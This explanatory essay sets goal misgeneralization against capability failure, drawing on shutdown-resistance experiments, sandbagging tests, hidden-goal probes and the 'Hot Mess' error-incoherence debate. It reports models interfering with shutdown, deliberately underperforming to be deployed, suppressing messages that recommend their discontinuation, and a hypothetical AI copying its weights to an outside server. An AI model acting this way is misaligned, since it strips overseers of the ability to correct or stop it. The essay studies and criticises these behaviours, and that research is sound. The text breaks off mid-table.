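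Even perfect feedback may not prevent such failures. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest AI. In the paper's example, an AI that answers questions about the weather may have learned to report what it believes, or to give the answer that a human evaluator would judge to be true. The two policies can earn the same reward on everything the developers are able to check, but may differ on something they can't observe, such as whether the sun was shining. An AI that learned the second policy is dishonest, but it need not lack any skill or knowledge.

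*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralization alongside a wider phenomenon, *emergent misalignment*, the kind of spread from cheating to sabotage that Anthropic observed in Claude. Training examples in research on emergent misalignment often show bad behaviour, such as harmful advice, but in CoinRun and the maths experiment none of the rewarded behaviour was wrong.

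### A wrong goal or a wrong belief?

The CoinRun agent seems to want to reach the end of the level, but one could also say that it wants the coin and wrongly believes coins are always at the end. Langosco and colleagues suggest at one point that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place, which sounds like a mistake about the world. Their formal definition does not help choose between these descriptions, because it compares different goals without considering different beliefs.

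Some of the evidence favours a wrong goal. The agent ran past coins in plain view, and it didn't stop to search at the wall where coins had always been. But the same behaviour could be an error if the agent can't recognise a coin away from the wall, or if it believes coins are always further to the right. If we may attribute any belief to the agent, we can't distinguish a wrong goal from an error by behaviour alone.

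For some systems, it hardly matters whether we describe a failure as a wrong goal or a lost skill. Shah and colleagues mention software for detecting skin cancer that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They suggest we can interpret its goal as detecting rulers. It seems at least as natural to say that the software uses a ruler as evidence of cancer, which may have worked well on its training photographs.

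The agent that followed the anti-expert could observe its own negative rewards, so if it had merely misjudged its guide, it should have changed course. That it didn't is evidence of a wrong goal, but not conclusive evidence. The guide had always been right in training, so the agent may never have learned to treat a bad reward as a reason to stop following, which would be a missing skill.

Looking inside a system can sometimes help researchers tell a wrong goal from a lost skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes to reconstruct a language model's internal map of a grid as it tried to reach a goal square. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this map had been accurate. In these cases, the model seems to have had the right goal but a false belief about where things were. However, the probes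 identified only about 70% of squares correctly, so some errors in the map may have come from the probes rather than the model.

The same model also showed signs of pursuing another goal. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suggest it may have associated keys with progress in games. So on one kind of task, the same model made some errors that look like false beliefs and others that look like the result of a competing goal.

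### Partly wrong goals and partly lost skills

Shah and colleagues also found a goal that was only partly wrong. In a simple game, an agent earned rewards for collecting apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which there were almost always monsters, so it learned to collect shields. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. But it collected fewer than an agent that always preferred shields to apples would have, so its goal was somewhere between the intended one and always preferring shields. Training on games of 100 steps fixed the problem.

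In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained it where keys were scarce. When they made keys plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless, which suggests it had learned the wrong goal. Occasionally, it also spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which it already had. It apparently mistook this inventory for part of the maze, so it was pursuing the wrong goal incompetently.

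A single false belief can also contribute to both kinds of failure. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. A bad estimate is a failure of skill, but it also makes the agent more likely to choose an unsuitable target. The agent will then seem to be pursuing a wrong goal, so better estimates reduce both problems.

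Language models can also lose track of a goal during a task. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it tested tended to drift from their assigned goals in long tasks that required them to adapt under pressure from competing aims. This seems to be partly because agents become more prone to repeating patterns as their context grows. Someone who saw a whole run might say that the agent had the right goal but lacked the skill to stick to it, though the end of the run alone might suggest that it had a different goal.

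Even so, the two axes can help researchers choose a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. Improving its world model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization. But if its model of rewards was systematically biased, a better world model could worsen goal misgeneralization, because the system would plan more competently for the wrong goal.

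### Soares's objection to the name

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks people use "goal misgeneralization" for two problems that need quite different solutions. He imagines an AI that tells people jokes and buys them flowers during training, so it seems to care about making them happy.

In one version, the AI cares about something it represents as happiness, but its concept differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks everyone in separate cells and pumps them full of opiates. Its developers needed to give it a better concept. In the other version, the AI never cared about happiness. It had a mixture of other goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happened to produce the right behaviour in training. When it becomes more powerful, the balance among those goals changes and it does something else. Its developers first needed to make it care about one particular thing.

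Soares finds the word "misgeneralization" misleading in both cases, but especially in the second. Like Christiano, he points out that people were never aiming at reproductive fitness, so those who use contraception aren't misapplying a concept of fitness. He also worries that the word makes the problem sound like a lack of skill that smarter systems will overcome. A smarter AI will probably understand what people mean by happiness but may still not pursue it.

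One reply is that the AI with the opiates may be doing exactly what its training rewarded, in which case the developers specified the reward badly and nothing has misgeneralized. Another is that both AIs have the wrong goal, and the second AI's goal is just messier.

Soares's distinction helps classify the CoinRun agent, which is closer to the AI that never cared about happiness. The coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, so there is little sign that the agent ever had a concept of "getting the coin" that it could extend wrongly. Gopher seems closer to the AI with the faulty concept, since it prompted the user for the value of 6 as though 6 were an unknown.

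### Disagreements with the definition by intent

In Christiano's example, an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned. But judging only by behaviour, the assistant would seem to be skilfully pursuing an unintended goal. If the error appeared only in a new situation, it would look like goal misgeneralization. The same issue arises with Gopher's needless question, which Christiano would call a misunderstanding if Gopher took the ten examples to mean that the user wanted a question every time.

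The two approaches also differ on incompetent systems with bad motives. Suppose an agent tries to copy a company's customer data for a competitor, but fails because the servers are unlike any it has seen before. Its skills didn't carry over, so this is capability misgeneralization. But the agent was never trying to do what the company wanted, so Christiano would call it misaligned.

Some failures fall outside the split. The random slip in version 6 of the deleted folder could happen as easily in a familiar situation as in a new one. In version 4, the agent deletes the folder to satisfy a script. If training had used the same script as its score, this would be specification gaming, because the agent would be getting a full score. For Christiano, the deletion is still an alignment failure.

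Version 2 shows how the split can be useful. Suppose that every folder with "test" in its name held junk during the agent's training. The agent could have learned to delete what the company doesn't need, or simply to delete folders called "test", and both would have earned the same reward. It then deletes a "test" folder of real customer records without opening the note that says the records are real. It may have used the name as a clue to what the company wanted, or it may have learned only to delete folders with that name. To test this, an experimenter could put the contents of the note directly into the prompt and run the task again. An agent that had used the name as a clue should now keep the folder, while one that had learned to delete folders called "test" might still delete it.

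## Why behaviour alone does not separate goals from errors

Suppose the experimenter puts the note into the prompt and the agent now keeps the folder. To conclude that the agent had been trying to help but had lacked a fact, we must assume that it acts fairly sensibly on whatever it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without some assumption of this kind, an agent's behaviour places no limit on what its aims could be.

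They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, the goal-inferring technique in Kosoy's objection to Christiano. People make systematic mistakes, so the software has to infer both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it. An engineer trying to explain the deleted folder has the same two unknowns.

### One deletion, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by two things. A *reward function*, R, gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent values it. A *planner*, p, is a rule that takes a reward function and produces a complete pattern of behaviour, π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation:

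p(R) = π

The planner p includes everything that can go wrong between wanting something and doing it, such as biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. In these terms, an alignment failure is a fault in R and a competence failure is a fault in p.

Suppose the clean-up agent can either keep the folder or delete it, and it deletes it. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of keeping | Value of deleting | How the planner chooses |
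|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest value |
| Perverse agent | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest value |
| Indifferent agent | 0 | 0 | Deletes, whatever the values |

The rational agent wants the folder gone, so its deletion is an alignment failure. The perverse agent wants to keep the folder, as the company does, but does the opposite of what serves its aim, so its deletion is an almost pure competence failure. The indifferent agent has no aim and resembles the "device" in Langosco and colleagues' test for goal misgeneralization.

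Watching the agent for longer doesn't help. Suppose the next day it keeps a folder of invoices. We can add that the rational agent values keeping them at 1, the perverse agent values keeping them at −1, and the indifferent agent's rule includes keeping them. We can do the same for every further observation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy π in full. Even then, every reward function R fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π.

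This ambiguity is worse than the one in CoinRun, where two goals led to the same behaviour in training. Friedl and colleagues call the CoinRun kind *goal-environment ambiguity*. An experimenter can often resolve it by finding a situation in which the two goals would lead to different actions, but only if the agent competently pursues whichever goal it has.

All three explanations predict the same behaviour, but the choice among them matters once someone changes the agent. If its developers improved its planning and left its aims alone, the perverse agent would start keeping customer records, while the rational agent would go on deleting them.

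### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

The perverse agent sounds absurd, and scientists usually get rid of absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their proof that this doesn't help starts from the fact that no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. A program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to produce π. So for every pair that fits, and some small constant c:

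K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

A program for π can also be turned into an absurd explanation very cheaply. To get the indifferent agent, add "ignore the reward function and do π". To get the rational agent, add "value whatever π does at 1 and everything else at 0, then take the highest value". So:

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + c

Together, these inequalities show that the absurd explanations are at most 2c more complex than the simplest one, so a sensible explanation can be only trivially simpler than they are.

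The perverse agent is an example of a more general problem. Any explanation (p, R) has a mirror image (−p, −R), which reverses both the values R and how the planner p responds to them. The reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and they add almost nothing to the length of the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish even the correct aim from its exact opposite.

The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, in which instructions like "take the highest value" are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time, or requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, and argue that similar tricks defeat both.

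Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than absurd ones. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include many such details. The conjecture is less convincing for a simple program than for a human, but the mirror-image argument applies to both.

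Observed behaviour alone, however much of it there is, therefore cannot prove that a failure was an error rather than the pursuit of a different aim. Some explanations are still more likely than others. People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not learn from observation. These are beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

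Smith and colleagues point out that we can be fairly certain what drives an animal, such as hunger or fear, and can therefore infer its beliefs from its actions. This approach may not carry over well to AI systems, because we are often unsure about both a language model's goals and its beliefs.

### Assuming which errors are likely

One way around the result is to decide in advance what kinds of error an agent might make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers what someone prefers from how they walk around a small map and choose a place to eat. The program allows for false beliefs, such as thinking the noodle shop is open when it is closed, and for giving in to temptation.

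To represent temptation, the program divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the person's impatience. If k is 1 and delays are in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind on the 30th day and takes the $100.

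In one test, the program's input showed someone eating at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Counting the visits suggests that the person preferred donuts, and a version of the program that made no allowance for temptation gave the same result. The full program put the probability that the person preferred the café at 59%. Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54% also thought the person preferred the café. Both figures are close to half, so they are weak evidence of what the person preferred, but they show that an assumption about errors can reverse the conclusion.

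Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't apply to the program because the program excludes perverse agents. Its setting for the quality of decisions runs from random choice to perfect choice, and no value describes someone who seeks the worst option. The restriction is sensible, but Evans and colleagues built it in rather than learning it from the person's choices. Agreement with human judges can't confirm it either, since the judges probably made the same assumption.

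If the assumptions are wrong, the inferred goal may be wrong too. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that the standard models of how people turn goals into behaviour don't match reality in most applications. Researchers try to improve these models by adding known biases by hand or by learning the planner from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exactly how far behaviour can depart from each of the most common models before the inferred reward function goes wrong. Applying such a result still requires knowing roughly how the agent errs. Psychologists have studied human errors for decades, but a language model's errors may not resemble them.

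### Looking inside the system

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the agent's internal workings could show which goal explains its behaviour. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. She stays in, which is consistent with two aims that are opposites in this hand. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the cards he needs.

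If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if it was below 50%. We could tell them apart this way only if we knew what the parts of the program represented. A variable called "chance of winning" might contain something else, and a language model's weights aren't labelled.

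Probes can partly make up for this. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested, on eight models with hidden goals, whether probes could distinguish a model's false denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it did not have. The probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the models, where guessing scores 50%. They scored only 63% on a model that deliberately underperformed at maths.

The researchers in such a test already know which denials are false, but someone investigating an unfamiliar system doesn't and has to trust that the probe still works. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks the clear examples of strategic deception needed to check whether it does, because labelling an example requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals.

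A probe for dishonesty can also miss a harmful aim that the model has no reason to hide. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two equally hostile models, one that concealed its hostility and one that gave justifications for it. The probes detected the first model well. But in the layers where the researchers looked for intent forming, the probes flagged the second model, the "fanatic", only 21% of the time, about as often as they flagged an honest model.

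### Testing whether the instructions were unclear

A third approach is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour persists. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. The interference might reflect a drive to survive, or the models might have been unsure which of their instructions mattered more.

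In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested the second explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They built a similar environment, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request maths problems one at a time and submit its answers at the end. The third problem came with a message that the next request would shut down the machine, so obeying meant leaving the task unfinished. They then varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

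| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same priority, and a newer model will replace this one, which the operators will wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

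A run counted as compliant only if Gemini immediately requested the next problem, so even trying to save its answers first was scored as a failure. The 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that Gemini resisted shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The instructions that worked for Gemini also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the idea that it was confused. In 89% of the cases where it failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the environment shows a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions but gives little evidence of misalignment. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

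BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication with o4-mini, found that similar clarifications reduced resistance from about 15% to zero. It used only 100 runs per version, so a remaining rate of 2% or 3% could have gone unnoticed.

### What the clearer instructions changed

Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to this experiment, because π already includes what a model does under every set of instructions. An indifferent agent with the rule "resist unless the prompt gives shutdown priority" would fit every row of the table. To conclude that Gemini was confused, we have to assume that it had similar aims in every version and pursued them fairly sensibly.

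We also have to assume that the new wording worked by making the instructions clearer, but it might only have made them more forceful. One reader of the study suggested that the models understood that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but gave more weight to an explicit order. If so, the behaviour disappeared because the order outweighed the goal, and it might return if the order were weaker or the goal more important.

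Palisade's later results make this objection harder to dismiss. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). According to the philosopher David Thorstad's summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 72% of runs when the prompt told it to allow shutdown, and in 67% when the prompt added that this applied even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction, but the instruction that left resistance at 67% already seems fairly clear. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, than in the user's message, although moving the instruction doesn't obviously make it less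 clear.

Thorstad nevertheless thinks that this is weak evidence for widespread resistance to shutdown, partly because the problem lies largely with one model and the experiments cover a single, harmless task. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than their own prompt. One difference is that theirs also explained how to comply. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently in a mistaken attempt to accept the shutdown. Since the researchers added this explanation and the rule about priority together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the rise from 84% to 100%.

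The version in which Gemini would be wiped tests for a survival drive only if Gemini believed it would be wiped. The researchers acknowledge that it may not have believed this, since it often suspected that it was in a simulation.

Even if we rule out a survival drive, the resistance was not necessarily an error. A model might keep working because it believes the user would want the answers, which is a mistake about the user's wishes. Or it might care more about finishing the task than about what the user wants, which is an alignment failure under Christiano's definition. Both models would shut down without trouble once the task was finished, so the last row of the table doesn't distinguish them. In the discussion of the study, one of the researchers argued that a goal that comes from the prompt is much less worrying than one a model carries between contexts, because a user can override the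 first kind by changing the prompt. That is a good reason to care about where a goal comes from, even when it is unclear whether to call the failure a mistake.

### Changing the incentives

An experimenter can learn more by also changing what the system stands to gain. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 environments where they could act against human wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. The researchers varied 12 features of the situation independently and collected more than 600,000 samples. Six features were "strategic", meaning they affected what a model pursuing a goal would gain from misbehaving. These included a threat to the AI and a conflict between its goal and the humans' goals. The other six, such as the date and explicit instructions not to misbehave, did not change the incentives.

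The two groups of features explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. A goal conflict multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5, which is some evidence that the models were pursuing goals. But as UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges, the conflict might also have made the option to delete a message more noticeable. For similar reasons, Järviniemi and colleagues avoid calling the behaviour "misaligned".

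They also warn about how experimenters choose their test cases. Suppose researchers write a scenario that includes a threat to the AI and adjust the scenario until a model misbehaves. If they then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour, they may conclude that the threat was the cause. But they selected that scenario because it produced an unusually high rate of misbehaviour, so almost any change would probably have lowered the rate.

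In version 4 of the deleted-folder example, the engineer could change the script so that the clean-up counts as complete even if the folder remains. If the agent then keeps the folder, the original script was probably the reason for the deletion. The engineer would still not know whether the agent had believed that the script reflected what the company wanted.

It is often hard to change only one thing in an experiment. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, models read that they would not be deployed if they scored above 50% on an arithmetic test. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below 50% in 60.5% of runs, and o3 in 31.6%. After the researchers made it clearer what the user wanted, these rates fell to 4.2% and zero. The researchers attributed the original behaviour to confusion. But they had also moved the deployment rule to a less prominent place and added a note saying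 that models would not see it. A model that wanted to be deployed might have overlooked the rule or thought it safer to ignore it.

One motive can also hide the effect of another. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, studied a model that was asked to improve a funding pitch and often added warnings that the company's product was used for mass surveillance. Removing the ethical concerns from the company's files reduced the warnings from 65% of runs to 35%. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but did once the researchers had removed several other motives. Testing only one factor at a time would have made the country seem irrelevant.

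*Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same kind of investigation, relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody can directly observe why a model acted as it did. Its methods indicated that one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, took shortcuts because it was disposed to choose actions that required less effort. The researchers found no evidence that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes, but they could not confidently rule this out.

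## Systematic errors and random errors

Because it is hard to establish why a model acted as it did, some researchers classify failures without referring to motives. They run a system many times on the same task and study the pattern of its errors. A system that goes wrong in the same way every time may be pursuing something its operator did not want, whereas errors that differ from run to run are hard to explain by any aim.

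The idea goes back to an essay by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023). Many people fear that a very intelligent AI would pursue a slightly wrong goal so relentlessly that it would overthrow governments to achieve it. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that this assumes intelligent systems are also *coherent*, meaning that their behaviour serves one consistent set of goals. Humans are intelligent, but he called us "a hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour. If AI systems are similarly incoherent, he argued, their failures will be more like industrial accidents than the relentless pursuit of a wrong goal.

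Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 colleagues for a small test. Four people listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, animals and other organisms, famous humans, and institutions. Five people ranked them by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein treated this as a pilot study, since the rankers disagreed widely about coherence and may have called something incoherent because they couldn't follow its plans. He also noted that a smarter entity could be less coherent and still better at achieving its goals, if its abilities grew fast enough to compensate.

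### Bias, variance and error incoherence

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the opinions with a measurement. They divided a system's error into two standard parts. *Bias* is the distance between the system's average result and the right one. *Variance* is how widely individual results scatter around that average.

error = bias² + variance

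error incoherence = variance / error

If error incoherence is 0, the system makes the same error every time. If it is 1, the system is right on average, and all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

Suppose two systems repeatedly estimate the length of a machine part. The first system's estimates are 0.2 cm too long on average, so its squared bias is 0.04, and their variance is 0.12. Its total error is 0.16, and its error incoherence, the share of total error due to variance, is 0.12/0.16, or 0.75. The second system has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03, so its error incoherence is also 0.75, though its total error is only 0.04. Error incoherence therefore doesn't measure how large or frequent a system's errors are.

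### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from the graduate-level GPQA and the broader MMLU, 500 programming tasks from SWE-Bench, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as how it would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers or runs for each.

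On the programming tasks, each automatic test counts as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If a model fails a test with probability p, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), which add up to p, so the error incoherence for that test is 1 − p. A test that the model fails in one run out of ten scores 0.9, and a test that it fails in nine out of ten scores 0.1. For a single test, the measure therefore depends only on the failure rate, and a failure counts as random because it is rare.

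The most robust finding was that, for every task and model, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues also split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half, which holds the difficulty constant. Accuracy differed little between the halves, but error incoherence was much higher in the longer one. This counts against one reader's objection that the finding was trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason to expect more wrong aims. The split doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors, since a model may go on for longer because it is already confused. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

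Averaging several answers reduced error incoherence much more. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If the first system in the example above averaged four estimates, its variance would fall from 0.12 to 0.03 and its error incoherence from 0.75 to 0.43. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for agents, because their actions may be irreversible.

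The results on model size were mixed when MMLU questions were grouped by difficulty, measured by how long a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than smaller models' on the easy questions, but more incoherent on the hardest group. On that group, incoherence also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3.

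In a separate experiment, they trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that these models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. The variation here came from starting the models at different points, not from chance, because the models always chose the most likely next symbol.

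*The Hot Mess of AI* predicts from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The accompanying blog post imagines an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down. The exception is when developers specify the training objective badly. Bias can come from a gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, or between that objective and what the developers intended. The researchers believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but when the objective is badly specified, they expect it to dominate the error as models become more capable, so they recommend more research on reward hacking.

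Newer agents are still inconsistent. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test based on scientific software, 28% of model-task pairs both succeeded and failed within three attempts. The Gemini agent's outcome changed on 33 of 85 tasks, compared with eight for the Astra agent. Harmful accidents can also be common when no hostile party is involved. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) put agents in environments with simulated technical faults and recorded unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity in 64.85% of 2,000 runs. This supports the prediction that accidents will matter, but behaviour this frequent is hard to explain as occasional random error.

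### Does a better model become a hotter mess?

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, re-examined the multiple-choice data and found that the measure can rise just because a model gets better. When each answer is a single letter, the error incoherence of a question is roughly:

(1 − share of answers that are the most common one) / (1 − share of answers that are correct)

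Two models that each depart from their usual answer one time in nine can get very different scores. A model whose usual answer is correct scores 1.0, the maximum, while one whose usual answer is wrong scores 0.125.

The same thing happens over a set of questions. For example, a weak model might answer two questions nine times each, getting the first wrong in the same way every time and the second wrong once. Only one of its ten errors departs from its usual answer, so it scores 0.1. A stronger model always gets the first question right and also errs once on the second. Its only error departs from its usual answer, so it scores 1.0. That score is correct by Hägele and colleagues' definition, since all of the stronger model's remaining error is random. But the stronger model is no more erratic than the weak one and makes a tenth as many errors.

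Graham and colleagues also applied four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of the three families. So larger models were more consistent in the ordinary sense, even where a larger share of their error was random. The finding on length is harder to discount this way, because models were less accurate on questions they reasoned about for longer, which by itself should have lowered error incoherence.

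The word "incoherence" added to the confusion. The original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* said that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned. The revised abstract says this about their failures and uses the term "error-incoherence". One of the paper's authors conceded in an online discussion that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what they studied. Other researchers use "incoherence" for the opposite part of the error. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests whether a model's probability estimates are consistent with one another, calls the persistent part "incoherence" and the scatter "instability". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) avoids the issue by treating consistency between runs as one aspect of reliability.

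### Ignorance, small biases and hidden aims

The most detailed criticism is *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It accepts the result on length but rejects the link between bias and misalignment. In the experiment with very small models, the smallest ones had a large bias because they were too weak to follow the right path, not because they had a different aim.

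Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the contrast between a lack of ability and a lack of "propensity" confusing, because a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a certain way, and inability could cause it. This position is consistent for someone who wants to describe only behaviour, but it means they can no longer infer a wrong goal from a systematic error. The model that learned a misprinted drug dose, for example, will make the same error every time without having a wrong goal.

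The critic also asked why a high error incoherence score should be reassuring. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 scores above 0.999, yet the tiny systematic part of its error might be the dangerous part. Sohl-Dickstein thought this would still be a much better position, since any unintended goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies of the system or over time.

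His reply works if the bias is small on every task, but a low average can hide a large bias on one task. Suppose a system fails at random in 10% of its runs on each of 1,000 tasks. Its overall error incoherence is 0.90. If it instead copies its weights to an outside server every time it runs one of those tasks, the overall figure falls only to 0.89.

A system that hid its aims during testing would not show even this small change. The critic argued that such a system would look friendly but "incoherent" during measurement, because researchers would see only its unintended mistakes. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive system fits the framework well, since it consistently brings about an outcome its developers do not want. That is true once the system acts on its aim, but the measure covers only what it does during the test. The blog post now says that the method's need for well-defined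 right answers limits what it can show about hidden objectives.

The two also disagreed about how model size affects error incoherence. According to the critic, it stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein countered that incoherence rose robustly with intelligence in two of the three experimental settings. But those two were the very small models and his 2023 survey, and neither is strong evidence about large language models. His more cautious summary, that greater intelligence does not *consistently* make errors more coherent, fits the data better.

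In the first version of the blog post, the researchers claimed more than their experiments supported. They used the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" and wrote that the findings shift alignment priorities. After the criticism, they changed the heading to a statement about errors and called their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures. Sohl-Dickstein admitted that parts of the post had been sloppy and took the blame. He still expects measured trends to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because other trends in machine learning have held from toy systems to large ones.

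One reader argued in partial defence that a system with strong general skills and a wrong goal should usually pursue that goal consistently, so if capable models' errors are mostly random, that is slight evidence that they are not such systems. But even this reader called the results "extremely weak evidence" that more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

### Inconsistent answers from misaligned models

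A system's behaviour can also vary for reasons other than random error. Graham and colleagues point out that an ambiguous question may have several reasonable readings, and a model may choose a different one each time. They interpret the shutdown experiments this way. A model's choices may also vary because it is indifferent between the options. In one study, models had to choose between saving people from different countries, and their choices varied. When later researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

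To exclude both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with clear answers or high stakes, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question.

Models that researchers had deliberately trained into bad behaviour were much less consistent. One that had learned to write insecure code took about 2.4 positions per question. When asked about unintended goals, it claimed in one answer to strive for power and in another to want to make the world a better place. Some of this inconsistency may come from lost ability, since the model also did worse at maths, but other models trained on narrow data were inconsistent without losing ability. Inconsistent behaviour is therefore poor evidence that training has left a model with good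 aims. Such a model may also have no stable aims, which is why Graham and colleagues doubt that these models are good stand-ins for a coherently misaligned AI.

### The deleted folder over many runs

Suppose the booking company restores the customer records and gives the agent the same task repeatedly, counting each deletion of the folder as a failure. The table applies the pass-or-fail formula to invented failure rates for versions 2, 4 and 6.

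| How the agent comes to delete the folder | Runs with a deletion | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2: it never opens the note | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
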